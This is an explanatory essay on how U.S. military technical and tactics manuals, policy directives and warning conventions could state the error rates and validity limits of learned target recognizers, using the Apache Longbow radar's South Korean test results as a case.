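# Can weapon tactics manuals carry the limits of learned target recognizers?

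## What are weapon tactics manuals and target recognizers?

A tactics manual is an official publication that tells crews how to fight with a given weapon or platform, such as a missile or a type of aircraft. A target recognizer is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes, such as tank, truck or patrol boat. Armed forces have relied on manuals for generations, while recognizers came into everyday use more recently. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, count automatic target recognition among the AI functions already routine in Ukraine.

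Crews learn many of their equipment's limits from manuals, and many of those limits are fixed numbers. For example, a bomb has to fall for a certain time before its fuze arms. Engineers can calculate that time, and it is the same over desert as over forest. Software that learned to recognize targets from examples makes mistakes at rates that change with the weather, the background, the variant of the target and the mix of objects in view. Manuals designed around fixed numbers may not be able to convey what a crew needs to know about such software.

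### The publications and their authors

A technical manual describes equipment, its operation and its engineering limits. Engineers write it, and operators and maintainers use it. A tactics manual explains how the crew should fight within those limits, including how high to fly on the approach, which weapon to choose and when to break off. Most of its writers are experienced operators.

Shorter publications accompany these two. A tactical memorandum gives units new tactics before the next edition of the full manual comes out. A weapon employment guide covers one weapon or a small group of weapons, and helps planners and crews match the weapon to a target and a delivery method. A pocket guide condenses the tactics manual for use in a cockpit.

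The U.S. Navy set out the division of labor for naval aviation in a public order, *OPNAV Instruction 3510.15A* (2008). The order lists three primary references for naval aviators: NATOPS (the Navy's standard procedures for operating its aircraft), a technical series, and a tactical series. Different authorities are responsible for the technical and tactical series.

Engineers at Naval Air Systems Command, under its Airworthiness Office, produce the technical series. Its volumes serve as a permanent flight clearance, the formal engineering permission to use the equipment within stated limits. The order requires them to include certain contents wherever they apply, such as the weapon loads an aircraft may carry, fuze arming times, and the lowest altitude from which a crew can release a bomb without flying into its fragments. The last item on the list is "weapon and mission systems limitations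 and descriptions", which would presumably cover a recognizer aboard a naval aircraft.

In 2008 the tactical series belonged to the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center, the Navy's school and development center for air combat. The volumes draw on lessons learned, exercises, operational evaluations and studies of the threat. Experts from fleet squadrons decide at conferences what goes into each one. Engineers from Naval Air Systems Command also attend, partly to collect the operators' suggestions for the command's own technical volumes.

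| Publication | Navy series number | Who sets the content |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reference, classified or unclassified | NTRP 3-22.2, 3-22.4 | Engineers at Naval Air Systems Command |
| Tactics manual, classified or unclassified | NTTP 3-22.1, 3-22.3, 3-22.7 | Experts from fleet squadrons |
| Tactical pocket guide | NTTP 3-22.5 | Experts from fleet squadrons |
| Operational Tactics Guide | none given | The Navy's operational test force |

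The tactical volumes depend on the technical ones. In the bomb fragment example, the engineers publish the minimum release altitude, and the fleet experts then design an attack that stays above it and clear of the enemy's guns. If the fleet experts think the figure is too cautious, they can raise this with the engineers, who are responsible for its accuracy. The two program managers also have orders to avoid duplicating each other's content and to keep a "proper division of tactical and technical information".

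The test force in the bottom row of the table tries out new equipment under realistic conditions and writes an Operational Tactics Guide in a format consistent with the other two series. The Navy uses those guides, along with test data and the manufacturer's documents, as source material for the permanent volumes. A limit that testers discover may therefore pass through an engineer's reference, a tactics manual and a pocket guide before it reaches the cockpit, and the pocket guide has less room for it than the engineer's reference. A minimum altitude is easy to keep at each stage because it is one number, but a page of error rates might be lost.

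In 2008 the Navy was already planning to move both series to digital media and keep printing only the pocket guides. Its technical products also included some software, such as mission-planning programs that take their limits from the technical references. The Airworthiness Office must approve any product the fleet uses in place of such a reference. The Navy therefore had a precedent for putting engineering limits in software under the same authority as the printed ones.

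This describes one service of one country in one year. Other armed forces, including other American ones, may divide the work between engineers and tacticians differently. The order covers how the volumes are produced, and the contents of the classified ones are not public.

### What a recognizer does

A helicopter crew might use a target recognizer while watching a road through a thermal camera. Many times a second, the camera produces a grid of numbers, one for the heat at each point in the scene. The recognizer searches the grid for patches that might contain an object and scores each patch for every class it has. One patch might get 0.81 for "tank", 0.12 for "truck" and very little for anything else. The recognizer then compares the patch's highest score with a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. If the score clears the threshold, the recognizer declares a class, and the crew sees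 a box on the screen labelled "tank". If the score falls short, the crew sees no box and can't tell a patch that just missed the threshold from an empty field.

Some real systems find and classify objects in a single pass, and some work on radar or sonar data instead of heat. But most of them compute a score from the data and declare a class if the score passes a threshold.

The score and the threshold are both easy to misunderstand. A score of 0.81 may not mean an 81 percent chance of being right, so testers have to check how often patches with that score really hold tanks. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also puts more boxes around tractors, so whoever sets it chooses which mistake the crew will meet more often. This is both a tactical and an engineering decision, which makes it hard to place in a system of publications that assigns tactics and engineering to different authors.

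Some recognizers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Radar signals suit this approach because an engineer can list the frequencies and pulse patterns that mark a hostile transmitter. Weapons that find such transmitters unaided have existed for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an example from the early 1990s. Visual appearance is much harder to put into rules, because a tank looks different from the front and from above, under a net, with its engine cold, or with fuel drums strapped to the back.

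Developers of a learned recognizer therefore don't write rules for what a tank looks like. They collect many example images, have people label what is in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the software's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers agree with the labels. An engineer can read hand-written rules and see that the program will miss a radar outside the listed frequencies, but can't find such gaps by reading weights. Developers find out what a learned recognizer misses by testing it, and a test covers only the circumstances that the testers thought of and could arrange.

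Those circumstances are the recognizer's operating conditions: range, weather, background, target variant and whatever else affects its performance. Its validity limit is the boundary of the conditions in which users can rely on its measured performance. Both are specific to one model version, meaning one trained state of the software. *Winning by the Rules* (Nathan Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that even small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behavior significantly, often in ways that are hard to trace. A retrained recognizer may have different weaknesses even if its name and screen are the same.

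### How often a recognizer is right

A recognizer's detection rate is the share of real targets that it declares to be targets. Its false-declaration rate is the share of non-targets that it declares to be targets. Testers can measure both by running the software on scenes whose contents they know. Both rates depend on the threshold and the operating conditions, so rates measured in clear weather in open country may be a poor guide to performance in a town in the rain.

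The helicopter crew, by contrast, sees a box labeled "tank" and wants to know whether there is a tank in it. The relevant measure is the predictive value, the share of the recognizer's target declarations that are correct. People easily confuse it with the detection rate, but the predictive value depends on the base rate, which is not a property of the software but the share of real targets among all the objects the recognizer examines.

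Suppose the crew is watching an armored column with hardly any civilian vehicles nearby. The recognizer has few chances to make a false declaration, so most of its boxes are right. Now suppose the same crew flies over a highway full of families leaving a city, with one or two tanks in the traffic. The recognizer examines thousands of cars and vans, and even if it mistakes only a small share of them for tanks, the false boxes can outnumber the true ones. The software is the same in both places, and its detection and false-declaration rates may be too if the weather and background are alike. A crew that trusted the boxes over the highway as much as it had over the column would be making a serious error.

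Reliance is how far an operator acts on the recognizer's output. Telling crews about the recognizer's limits is worthwhile mainly because it might bring their reliance into line with the predictive value they are actually getting.

### What American policy requires of the manuals

The main American rulebook on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012, and the January 2023 edition was still the latest as of March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous category explicitly includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible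 targets and point them out to the operator, so an armed helicopter with the recognizer described above would belong to it.

For both categories, the military services must establish training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (the kind of material found in a tactics manual). They must also review them periodically so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The department does not specify which publication should include the limitations, or whether a crew should receive them as numbers, as warnings or in a classroom.

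Enforcement varies by type of system. Before the military fields most kinds of autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that adequate training, tactics and doctrine exist and that operators and commanders use them to understand the system's limits. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. The duty to write and revise the material still applies to them, but the directive doesn't require anyone at that level to check it. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so even the duty to write and revise the material doesn't apply to a recognizer on an unarmed surveillance drone, although the recognizer's declarations may lead to a strike by someone else.

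In one case, the directive relies on tactics to make up for what a machine cannot do. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and their seekers may not distinguish the tank the operator chose from another nearby. The department still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous because tactics, techniques and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The weapon's legal category therefore depends partly on whether the crew follows its manual.

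Recognizers raise a related difficulty because they identify objects by class. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class or a model of tank does not count as one. A recognizer's "tank" label therefore cannot replace the operator's choice. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Software that recognizes tanks can find tanks in the area, but it is much less clear that it can tell which ones belonged to the formation. A crew would need to know before launch whether it can.

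A requirement also does not guarantee that the work gets done. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Officials described AI projects that do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines, and the projects the office surveyed included target recognition. Those guidelines are broader than the rules on manuals, so the finding is only indirect evidence about what crews receive.

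### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated version. The memorandum also requires a review every year, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, as CSIS noted.

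Trump's order for the update mentions accounting for rapidly evolving AI and respecting the chain of command, but it contains no instruction about operators' understanding of limits. The closest provision is in a separate passage on training, which calls for a curriculum within 120 days to teach national security personnel about the current AI frontier, "including its capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". Such general training is useful, but a crew would not learn from it how its own recognizer performs in fog.

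Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgment. A department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. If so, it is very important that operators know the software's limits. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition at the Pentagon, was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields.

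In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the department had issued the new version. Twenty days after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still treated the directive's senior review as current and linked to the directive as the policy in force. They did not establish whether an update existed, and the department could have finished one without publicizing it. The January 2023 edition is the latest whose wording on operators and limitations is known to be public.

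## How do the manuals state what equipment cannot do?

Directive 3000.09 requires the services to help operators understand a system's limitations, but it doesn't specify how to write them down. Manual writers, and the engineers who issue the clearances that manuals are based on, have at least four ways to do it. They can forbid a use. They can print a numerical envelope, the range of values within which the equipment works or is safe. They can describe reduced performance, such as how much range a radar loses in heavy rain. Or they can list degraded modes, so that the crew knows what still works after a part fails. These forms differ in how much the writer must know beforehand and in what the crew must notice at the time.

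### Four forms of limit

The cockpit displays of the AH-64D, a version of the U.S. Army's Apache attack helicopter, marked positions with icons. In *AH-64D Longbow Apache* (2004), the Pentagon's operational test office reported that digital messages could reach the cockpit late without the crew readily noticing. The helicopter's airworthiness release, the Army's formal permission to fly it, prohibited crews from using the icons to locate friendly forces in combat.

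A manual can include such a ban even if nobody knows how often the icons are wrong, or by how far. The ban applies in every fight, so crews don't have to judge when it applies, but they also lose the use of the icons that are right. An equivalent rule for a recognizer might forbid crews to fire based on a "tank" label alone. It would stay valid through fog, new target variants and retraining, but crews that obeyed it still wouldn't know whether to expect one bad label an hour or thirty.

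The same test report also covers a numerical envelope, the Army's published charts of the AH-64D's performance. In 2004, nine years after the helicopter's initial operational test, flight testing confirmed that the charts needed refinement. The Army was still working out how large the corrections had to be, and Boeing had by then delivered 367 of the helicopters. An envelope therefore depends on measurement, as an error rate does, and can be inaccurate for years. But a crew can compare an envelope with instrument readings. A pilot who knows the aircraft's weight, the temperature and the altitude can find the right line on a chart. No cockpit instrument shows how far today's trucks differ from the ones in a recognizer's training images.

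A public specification has good examples of the other two forms, and it stands in here for manuals that are not public. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Combat System Technical Operations Manual (CSTOM) Requirements* (2002) sets the rules for manuals on a warship's combat system, the radars, sonars, computers, guns and missiles that together find and fight threats. It requires writers to describe how search radars perform in clear conditions, under jamming, and when weather, sea clutter (radar echoes from waves) or land behind the target degrades detection. For sonar, writers must supply drawings of the expected detection range in a variety of water conditions. These descriptions of reduced performance are useful as long as the crew can tell which condition it is in, as it usually can with rain.

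The same specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, contains the rules on degraded modes. Writers must define configurations in which selected equipment is out of action and describe what the combat system can still do in each. This works because a failed radar is easy to notice. But when a recognizer processes an image of an unfamiliar kind of truck, no part has failed, and it keeps drawing boxes as before.

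### The rules for a warship's manual

Volume 4 of each of these ship manuals covers capabilities and limitations. It is meant to help the senior people who run the combat system develop the ship's own doctrine, the standing decisions about how the ship will fight. Training schools also use it. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* encourages writers to use charts, graphs and matrices as fully as possible, and requires them to explain each one in the text. The page format would therefore allow a table of how often a recognizer confuses one class with another.

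The volume begins by sorting the expected air, surface and subsurface threats into categories, and then describes the environments in which the ship may have to operate, including weather, visibility, sea state, land background and electromagnetic emissions. Every later statement about capabilities and limitations must rest on these declared conditions. A recognizer needs something similar. Its developers could state a validity limit in the same way, by declaring that their performance figures hold for daylight, light rain and open water.

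Two of a recognizer's operating conditions, target variant and the mix of objects in view, fit less well. Target variant would have to go under the threat categories, which the specification describes as generic, but a recognizer may handle one variant of a patrol boat much better than another. The mix of objects has no obvious place, because the categories are for threats and so leave out the fishing boats and airliners that determine the base rate. The section on IFF (identification friend or foe, equipment that sends a coded radio query and listens for the right reply) does mention friendly aircraft, but as a load on the system. Writers must give the maximum number of friendly tracks it can process.

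For some functions the specification also lays down an order of description. In the chapter on engagement, writers start with electronic countermeasures in a typical, undegraded case, which is defense against aircraft and missiles in manual mode and a clean environment. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* then lists eight changes whose effects they must describe:

- another type of mission
- automatic or semiautomatic mode
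- damage to or failure of equipment
- other categories of threat
- several missions at once
- bad weather or jamming
- restrictions on the ship's own emissions
- a reduced crew

Even if each of these eight had only two states, they would combine in 256 ways. No manual could describe every combination, and the specification does not require it, so a writer can describe the eight effects one at a time and leave the reader to combine them. That is reasonable for a radar whose range shrinks in rain and again under jamming, because an experienced officer can make a fair guess at the combined effect. It is riskier for software whose errors in fog may have little to do with its errors on a new target variant.

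In 2002 the Navy treated manual operation as the typical case in most of the volume and automatic operation as a variation on it. A tactics manual for a ship that relied heavily on a recognizer would probably have to reverse this.

The specification also covers the limits of people. Writers must address how fatigue constrains a crew at battle stations and how proficient operators are at judging what a display shows. In principle, a manual in this format could therefore include a statement about reliance, such as a warning that tired operators accept labels they would otherwise question.

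The Navy separates technical publications from tactical ones, so Volume 4 has to keep to technical matters. Its writers may not suggest how a captain should position or use the ship's weapons and sensors in a fight, unless they need an example to show what the system can do. For a recognizer, this rule would split the information a crew needs between the two kinds of publication. Volume 4 could give the detection rate and the false-declaration rate at each threshold, but it could not advise a captain to raise the threshold near a fishing port. The predictive value would be even harder to place, because it depends on where the commander sends the ship, which the engineers who write the volume don't know.

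### Identification and its errors

The chapter on threat processing is the part of the specification closest to a recognizer's job. It covers how the combat system enters, tracks, identifies and classifies what its sensors detect. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires writers to describe the merits of several sources of identification: IFF, intelligence reports, operational orders, receivers that pick up another ship's or aircraft's radar emissions, and the "ordered maneuver response". In the last of these, the ship might, for example, tell an approaching aircraft to turn away and watch what it does. Writers must also tabulate the typical time each means of identification takes. Automatic threat identification is one of the main topics they must cover.

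A table of times is useful to a ship with a missile on its way, but the section does not require anyone to report how often a source is wrong. The Navy did think identification deserved attention, since nearly the same paragraph also opens the chapter on detection, where it looks like a copying error. The paragraph does not mention mistakes in either place.

The same chapter does require a table of accuracies for radar, optical, sonar and IFF data, among others. These appear to be accuracies of position rather than identification, since the chapter's introduction refers to errors in bearing, range and altitude. Even for IFF, which exists to tell friends from others, the accuracy that writers must report in the detection chapter is that of range, altitude and bearing. A crew with such a table would know how precisely the system had located an aircraft but could still not know how likely it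 was to have misidentified it.

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* comes closest to requiring error rates in a general sentence that tells writers to describe the combat system's capabilities and limitations in identifying and classifying threats "in relation to specific threat categories". A conscientious writer could meet this requirement with a table of misidentifications by category, but a remark that the system sometimes has trouble telling small boats apart could also meet it. The text for chapters 8 to 11, which cover the steps from detection to pairing weapons with threats, does not require a misidentification rate.

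The chapter on threat evaluation goes further into the software. In threat evaluation, a combat system works out how dangerous each track is from its position, course, speed, altitude and identity. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires writers to describe the limitations "inherent in the methods and algorithms" that the ship's tactical computers use for this. An engineer can work out the limitations of hand-written rules at a desk, but for a learned recognizer the writer would need test results. The requirement applies to the ranking of threats, and the specification has no matching sentence for the software that identifies them.

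The ships' manuals may contain error rates, because the specification sets only minimum requirements and writers may add to them. If a ship has a function that the specification doesn't mention, writers must give it equal coverage, so a newly installed recognizer would have to be documented. But equal coverage would mean describing its merits and times. A writer could comply by reporting that the recognizer classifies a surface contact in two seconds and works best by day, without giving an error rate.

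The specification also provides for missing information. If engineers find that a subsystem's documentation lacks necessary data, the combat system manual carries this "bridge-the-gap data" in an appendix until somebody updates the subsystem's own manual. A recognizer's error rates could go in that appendix if an engineer decided that the documentation was incomplete without them, but the 2002 rules gave engineers little reason to decide that.

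The Navy has since cancelled this specification, as EverySpec's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B, Associated Detail Specification* (2002) records, and replaced it with a broader one, MIL-DTL-24784/22. The replacement also took over from seven other specifications, according to the standards seller Intertek Inform, and its 85 pages cover manuals for ships' machinery, electronics and weapons as well as combat systems. Standards.ie's *MIL-DTL-24784-22 Revision A Notice 1* (2023) lists it as current. The 2002 wording is therefore good evidence of how the Navy thought about identification when automatic systems were already at sea, but weaker evidence of what manuals must include today.

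### What naval aviation has to print

The rules for naval aircraft are much shorter. The U.S. Navy's 2008 order requires the technical volumes to include the weapon loads, fuze arming times, minimum release altitudes and system limitations already mentioned. The volumes must also give the authorized configurations of stores (bombs, fuel tanks and anything else an aircraft carries and can release), the limits on carrying stores and separating them safely from the aircraft, and the maximum length of a stick, a row of bombs released in one pass.

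All of these except the system limitations are permitted combinations or numbers. The system limitations could take any form, including error rates, but the order describes all the mandatory contents as information related to safety of flight. A recognizer that labels a bus as a tank endangers the people in the bus, not the aircraft, so an engineer could reasonably decide that its error rate is not mandatory content. The error rate might instead go in the "weapon systems employment data", which the same engineers must provide but for which the order lists no required contents.

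A manual may also have to include limits that crews are not required to obey. *Technical Manual Number Assignments*, a guide to naval aviation's publications, describes tactical manuals whose procedures are advisory except in certain mandatory areas, including aircraft operating limitations, limits on external stores, and weapon fuzing. Aviators could use their own judgment about how to attack, but they had to obey the limits on how much they carried under the wings.

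An error rate is hard to state as a limit because a pilot can't violate a false-declaration rate of 3 percent the way he or she can violate a minimum altitude. Someone first has to turn the rate into a rule, for example that crews must check every labeled object through a second sensor when flying near civilian traffic. Choosing that rule means weighing the risk to civilians against the time the crew loses, which is a tactician's job. The rate would therefore probably appear in an engineer's volume, where it isn't binding, and any rule based on it would need separate approval from the people who write tactics.

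The Navy issued a new edition of the order, 3510.15B, in June 2018, according to the document catalogue GlobalSpec. The mandatory contents may therefore have changed since 2008.

### The Longbow radar

American crews have worked with an automatic target classifier for almost three decades. The Apache helicopter's Longbow fire control radar detects, locates, classifies and prioritizes targets. It sits in a dome above the rotor, so it can look over a ridge while the rest of the helicopter stays hidden. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman build the radar in a joint venture. Lockheed Martin's *LONGBOW FCR* dates full-rate production to 1996 and the first equipped unit to 1998, and reports 500 deliveries.

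According to Military Machine, a website about military equipment, one sweep of the radar takes about six seconds and can cover up to 128 targets. The radar classifies each target by type, such as tracked vehicle, wheeled vehicle, air defense system or helicopter. It is therefore a recognizer, whether or not its developers trained it on examples, and can make the same mistakes as any other recognizer.

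The radar's classes are also coarse. "Tracked vehicle" covers an enemy tank, a friendly tank and a bulldozer, so even with a correct label, a crew needs other information to know which of these it is facing.

The Apache is designed so that its crew can visually check the labels the radar gives to targets. The radar passes a target's location to the helicopter's main sight, which has optical and thermal cameras, for what Northrop Grumman's *AN/APG-78 Longbow Fire Control Radar* calls "positive target identification". This is sensible, but the makers also promote the radar as a way to fight in bad weather and through smoke and dust, where cameras tend to work less well. The crew would then find the labels hardest to check when it most needed the radar.

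Crews get their orders and advice from the U.S. Army, not from a manufacturer's description of a workflow. The Army has published two manuals for attack helicopter units, one before the radar arrived and one after. *Attack Helicopter Operations* (1997) came out a year before the first unit received the radar. According to its preface, new aircraft such as the AH-64D would change the tactics in the book, and the next edition would cover those changes. Until then, units were to apply the doctrine within their own capabilities and limitations and develop their own procedures.

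The next edition, the U.S. Army's *Attack Reconnaissance Helicopter Operations* (2007), appeared ten years later. Most of it covers missions, command, employment and supply. One appendix describes aircraft characteristics and includes a heading for limitations. Another, on working with ground troops, lists risk factors for fratricide (attacks on one's own side) and measures to prevent it.

Both books are mainly for people who plan and direct a battalion's operations. Instructions about the radar's mistakes would fit better in the aircrew training manual, which covers the tasks that an individual crew must perform. The Army's current version for the AH-64D is not public, according to the AskTOP web page that hosts part of the old one, *TC 1-251 C1 Training Circular Aircrew Training Manual Attack Helicopter AH-64D*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the current manual gives crews an error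 rate for each class, or when it requires them to confirm a class through the sight.

### Four South Korean tests

Tests in South Korea provide some evidence of how the radar can go wrong. The country bought 36 of the later AH-64E helicopters and fitted six with the Longbow radar. Defense News' *South Korea's Apache radars fail to recognize correct number of targets* (2018) describes tests that the country's arms procurement agency reported to Lee Jong-myung, an opposition lawmaker. The main operational test took place in October and November 2017.

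| Setting | Targets present | Targets the radar counted |
|---|---|---|
| Air assault test | 4 | 101 |
| Mountains, at 6 km | 18 | 9 |
| Mountains, at 3 km | 18 | 5 |
| Over water | not given | 0 |

In the air assault test, at most about 4 percent of the 101 declarations were correct, assuming they included all four designated targets and nothing else in the area was a real target. The account doesn't break down the other 97, which may have been echoes from the ground, civilian vehicles, or the same few objects counted many times. The cause would matter to anyone writing a manual. A crew can be wary of rocky slopes if the extra marks are ground echoes, and can treat a cluster of marks as one vehicle if the radar is double-counting, but neither precaution helps if the marks are farm trucks.

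The mountain results are also odd because the radar seems to have done worse at closer range. If none of the declarations was false, it found half of the targets at 6 kilometers and only 28 percent at 3 kilometers. An envelope with a maximum range rests on the assumption that nearer targets are easier. Terrain may have hidden more of the nearer vehicles, or the radar may have merged vehicles that stood close together, but two trials are too few to tell.

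These results need some caution because they come from a press account of an agency's report to a politician who was critical of the purchase. They are also single counts, and the account does not indicate how often the testers repeated each trial. They cover the number of targets and not their classes, so they do not show how often the radar confuses a truck with a tank. However, the procurement agency attributed the problems to software glitches and the lack of a naval detection capability, so it did not dispute that something was wrong. Lockheed Martin's office in Seoul declined to comment.

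The failure over water was the most serious for South Korea. Lee said the main purpose of the purchase was to help stop North Korean speedboats and hovercraft from reaching the country's western border islands. This failure would also be the easiest result to put in a manual, since one sentence could tell crews not to rely on the radar to find boats. A manual could describe the mountain results as reduced performance once further trials had separated the effect of range from that of terrain. The 101 targets are much harder to put in a manual. No part had failed, so a list of degraded modes would not cover them, and no measured quantity had gone outside its envelope. A crew would need a false-declaration rate and the conditions that raise it, but the Navy's specification did not require that kind of figure for identification.

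The fleet had been fully operational since the December after the tests, so crews were flying with these faults while the agency sought a remedy. The U.S. Army replied that it could update the radar's software under its own upgrade program. Detecting ships would require an additional device, which South Korea would probably have to pay for.

In the United States, the Pentagon's rules call for operational testing on all programs, partly to support "warfighter understanding of capabilities and limitations", according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Testers must also examine later upgrades that materially change a system's performance. The rules therefore provide for measuring errors both at the start and after such changes, but a test report and a crew's manual are separate documents with different authors.

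South Korea eventually chose a larger upgrade. In September 2022 its procurement agency announced it would spend 400 billion won, about $292 million, to bring all 36 helicopters to a standard called Version 6 between 2023 and 2027. Kadidal (2022), writing for the defense publisher Janes, expected the work to let the radar handle more targets at once. Northrop Grumman now also offers a maritime targeting mode for the AH-64E and a detection range of 16 kilometers, twice the original 8. If the South Korean helicopters receive that mode, a warning about boats would go out of date one aircraft at a time, and crews in the same battalion might need different pages for some years.

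## What do WARNING, CAUTION and NOTE express?

American manuals label notices WARNING, CAUTION or NOTE, depending on what could happen if the reader ignored them. Drafting rules then determine where each notice goes and what it has to contain. A notice telling South Korean crews not to rely on their radar to find boats would fit these rules easily, because the radar found none, but a notice about a recognizer that is right most of the time is harder to fit.

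### The definitions

*MIL-DTL-23618H(AS)*, a specification for naval aviation maintenance manuals, reserves WARNING for procedures and practices that could injure or kill someone, or endanger health, "if not correctly followed". CAUTION marks those that could damage or destroy equipment if not correctly followed. NOTE marks a procedure or condition that needs emphasis, and its definition mentions no harm.

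Naval flight manuals use the same three headings with slightly different definitions. According to *Introduction to NATOPS & T-45A Configuration* (2003), a training text for pilots of a Navy jet trainer, a WARNING can also concern a condition, and harm may follow if the pilot does not carefully observe or follow what the notice describes. The extra word "condition" is useful for a recognizer because a crew can observe a condition such as fog but cannot follow it as they would a procedure.

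All these definitions classify hazards by the kind of harm, and they indicate likelihood only with the words "could" and "may". Suppose skipping one step of a refueling procedure burns someone one time in a million, while skipping another ruins a valve every time. The first step gets a WARNING and the second gets a CAUTION, but the headings don't show that the valve damage is a million times more likely than the burn.

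The public rules are for technical and flight manuals. They stand in here for the rules on classified tactics manuals, which may differ.

### How writers must draft a notice

*MIL-DTL-87268D*, a specification for interactive manuals that people read on a screen, requires a warning or caution to give four pieces of information in this order:

1. the specific nature of the hazard
2. the steps that avoid or minimize it
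3. the location of its source
4. the consequences of ignoring the notice, unless they are obvious

A notice about a helicopter's exhaust might read, "The exhaust duct can burn skin. Wear heat-resistant gloves when opening the panel behind the left engine." The writer can leave out the consequences because the reader already knows what a burn is.

The text must be simple, straightforward and "non-exaggerated". It must also contain everything the reader needs to reduce the hazard, so pointing to a table in an appendix isn't enough. *MIL-DTL-87268D* allows steps in a warning only if they avoid or correct the hazard. The naval aviation specification bars procedural steps from notices altogether. It also requires notices to be concise and unnumbered.

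Warnings and cautions come before the step they apply to, so a mechanic reads about a hot duct before touching the panel. If one step needs several notices, the warning comes first, then the caution, then the note. Unlike warnings and cautions, notes may follow descriptive text, but *MIL-DTL-87268D* prohibits placing them after the procedural step they concern.

Placing a notice before a step works well when the hazard belongs to that step. But a recognizer may draw boxes around objects throughout a flight, and its error rate may rise halfway through when it starts to rain. Firing is the closest thing to a hazardous step, so a writer could put a notice before it in every engagement procedure.

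The writer might also treat the recognizer's errors as a general precaution, which would put them in the manual's safety summary instead of its text. *MIL-STD-38784A*, a Pentagon style standard for technical manuals, requires every manual with warnings or cautions to have a safety summary near the front. Army manuals put theirs inside the front cover. Writers may not repeat the summary's general precautions in the text. In the standard's example, a warning that a soldering iron is hot belongs only in the summary of an electronics manual, but it belongs in the text of a propeller manual, where soldering may be unusual.

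By the same reasoning, a manual for crews who use a recognizer on every flight might mention its errors once, at the front, and omit them at the firing step, where crews need the notice. The case for doing so would grow stronger as the recognizer became more routine. The Department of Defense (2020) has since replaced this edition with revision B, which may treat general precautions differently.

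### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Naval flight manuals use verbs rather than the heading to show whether an instruction is mandatory, so a WARNING can contain a recommendation rather than a requirement. In the T-45A training text, "shall" makes an action mandatory, "should" recommends it, and "may" and "need not" leave it optional.

In instructions for using a recognizer, the verb could matter more than the heading. "Crews should confirm labels through the sight" and "crews shall confirm labels through the sight" could both appear under WARNING. If smoke blocked the sight, only the version with "should" would allow a crew to fire.

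OPNAV's *Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization* (May 2022), the Navy's general flight instructions, explains that it uses words such as "normally" and "usually" because it is often not feasible to specify every situation in which a provision applies. Aviators may not treat these words as loopholes. This convention could cause confusion in an entry on a recognizer. "The recognizer usually distinguishes trucks from tanks" describes how often it succeeds, but naval aviators know "usually" as a sign that the writer couldn't list all the cases.

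### Where the probability goes

The Pentagon's engineers do estimate how likely accidents are. They use MIL-STD-882E, the department's system safety standard, which dates from May 2012. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, presented the new edition to an industry conference that year. An engineer gives each hazard one severity level and one probability level, and looks up the pair in a matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
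|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Death counts as catastrophic, so a fatal accident is a High risk if it is frequent and a Medium risk if it is improbable. A notice about it has the heading WARNING in both cases. That heading can also apply in the other severity categories, because its definition includes injury without stating how bad the injury must be. Two hazards that engineers rated High and Low could therefore have the same heading in the manual.

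The matrix is for officials who decide whether to accept a risk. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center, U.S. Air Force rules from May 2026 require the commander's approval for a High risk and a new review every year or whenever someone modifies the system. Those rules still refer to the 882E matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare edition 882F if the department decided to keep and revise the standard.

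It makes sense to give officials the probability and crews the instruction if the probability is much the same on every flight. The mechanic doesn't need to know how often the duct burns people, because the gloves are always worth wearing. A recognizer's errors depend heavily on where the crew takes it. An engineer might rate a fatal misidentification as remote over open country and probable over a crowded highway, which would move it from Serious to High. The WARNING would be the same in both places. (MIL-STD-882E also has a separate method for assessing software's contribution to risk, so the matrix would be only part of the engineer's work.)

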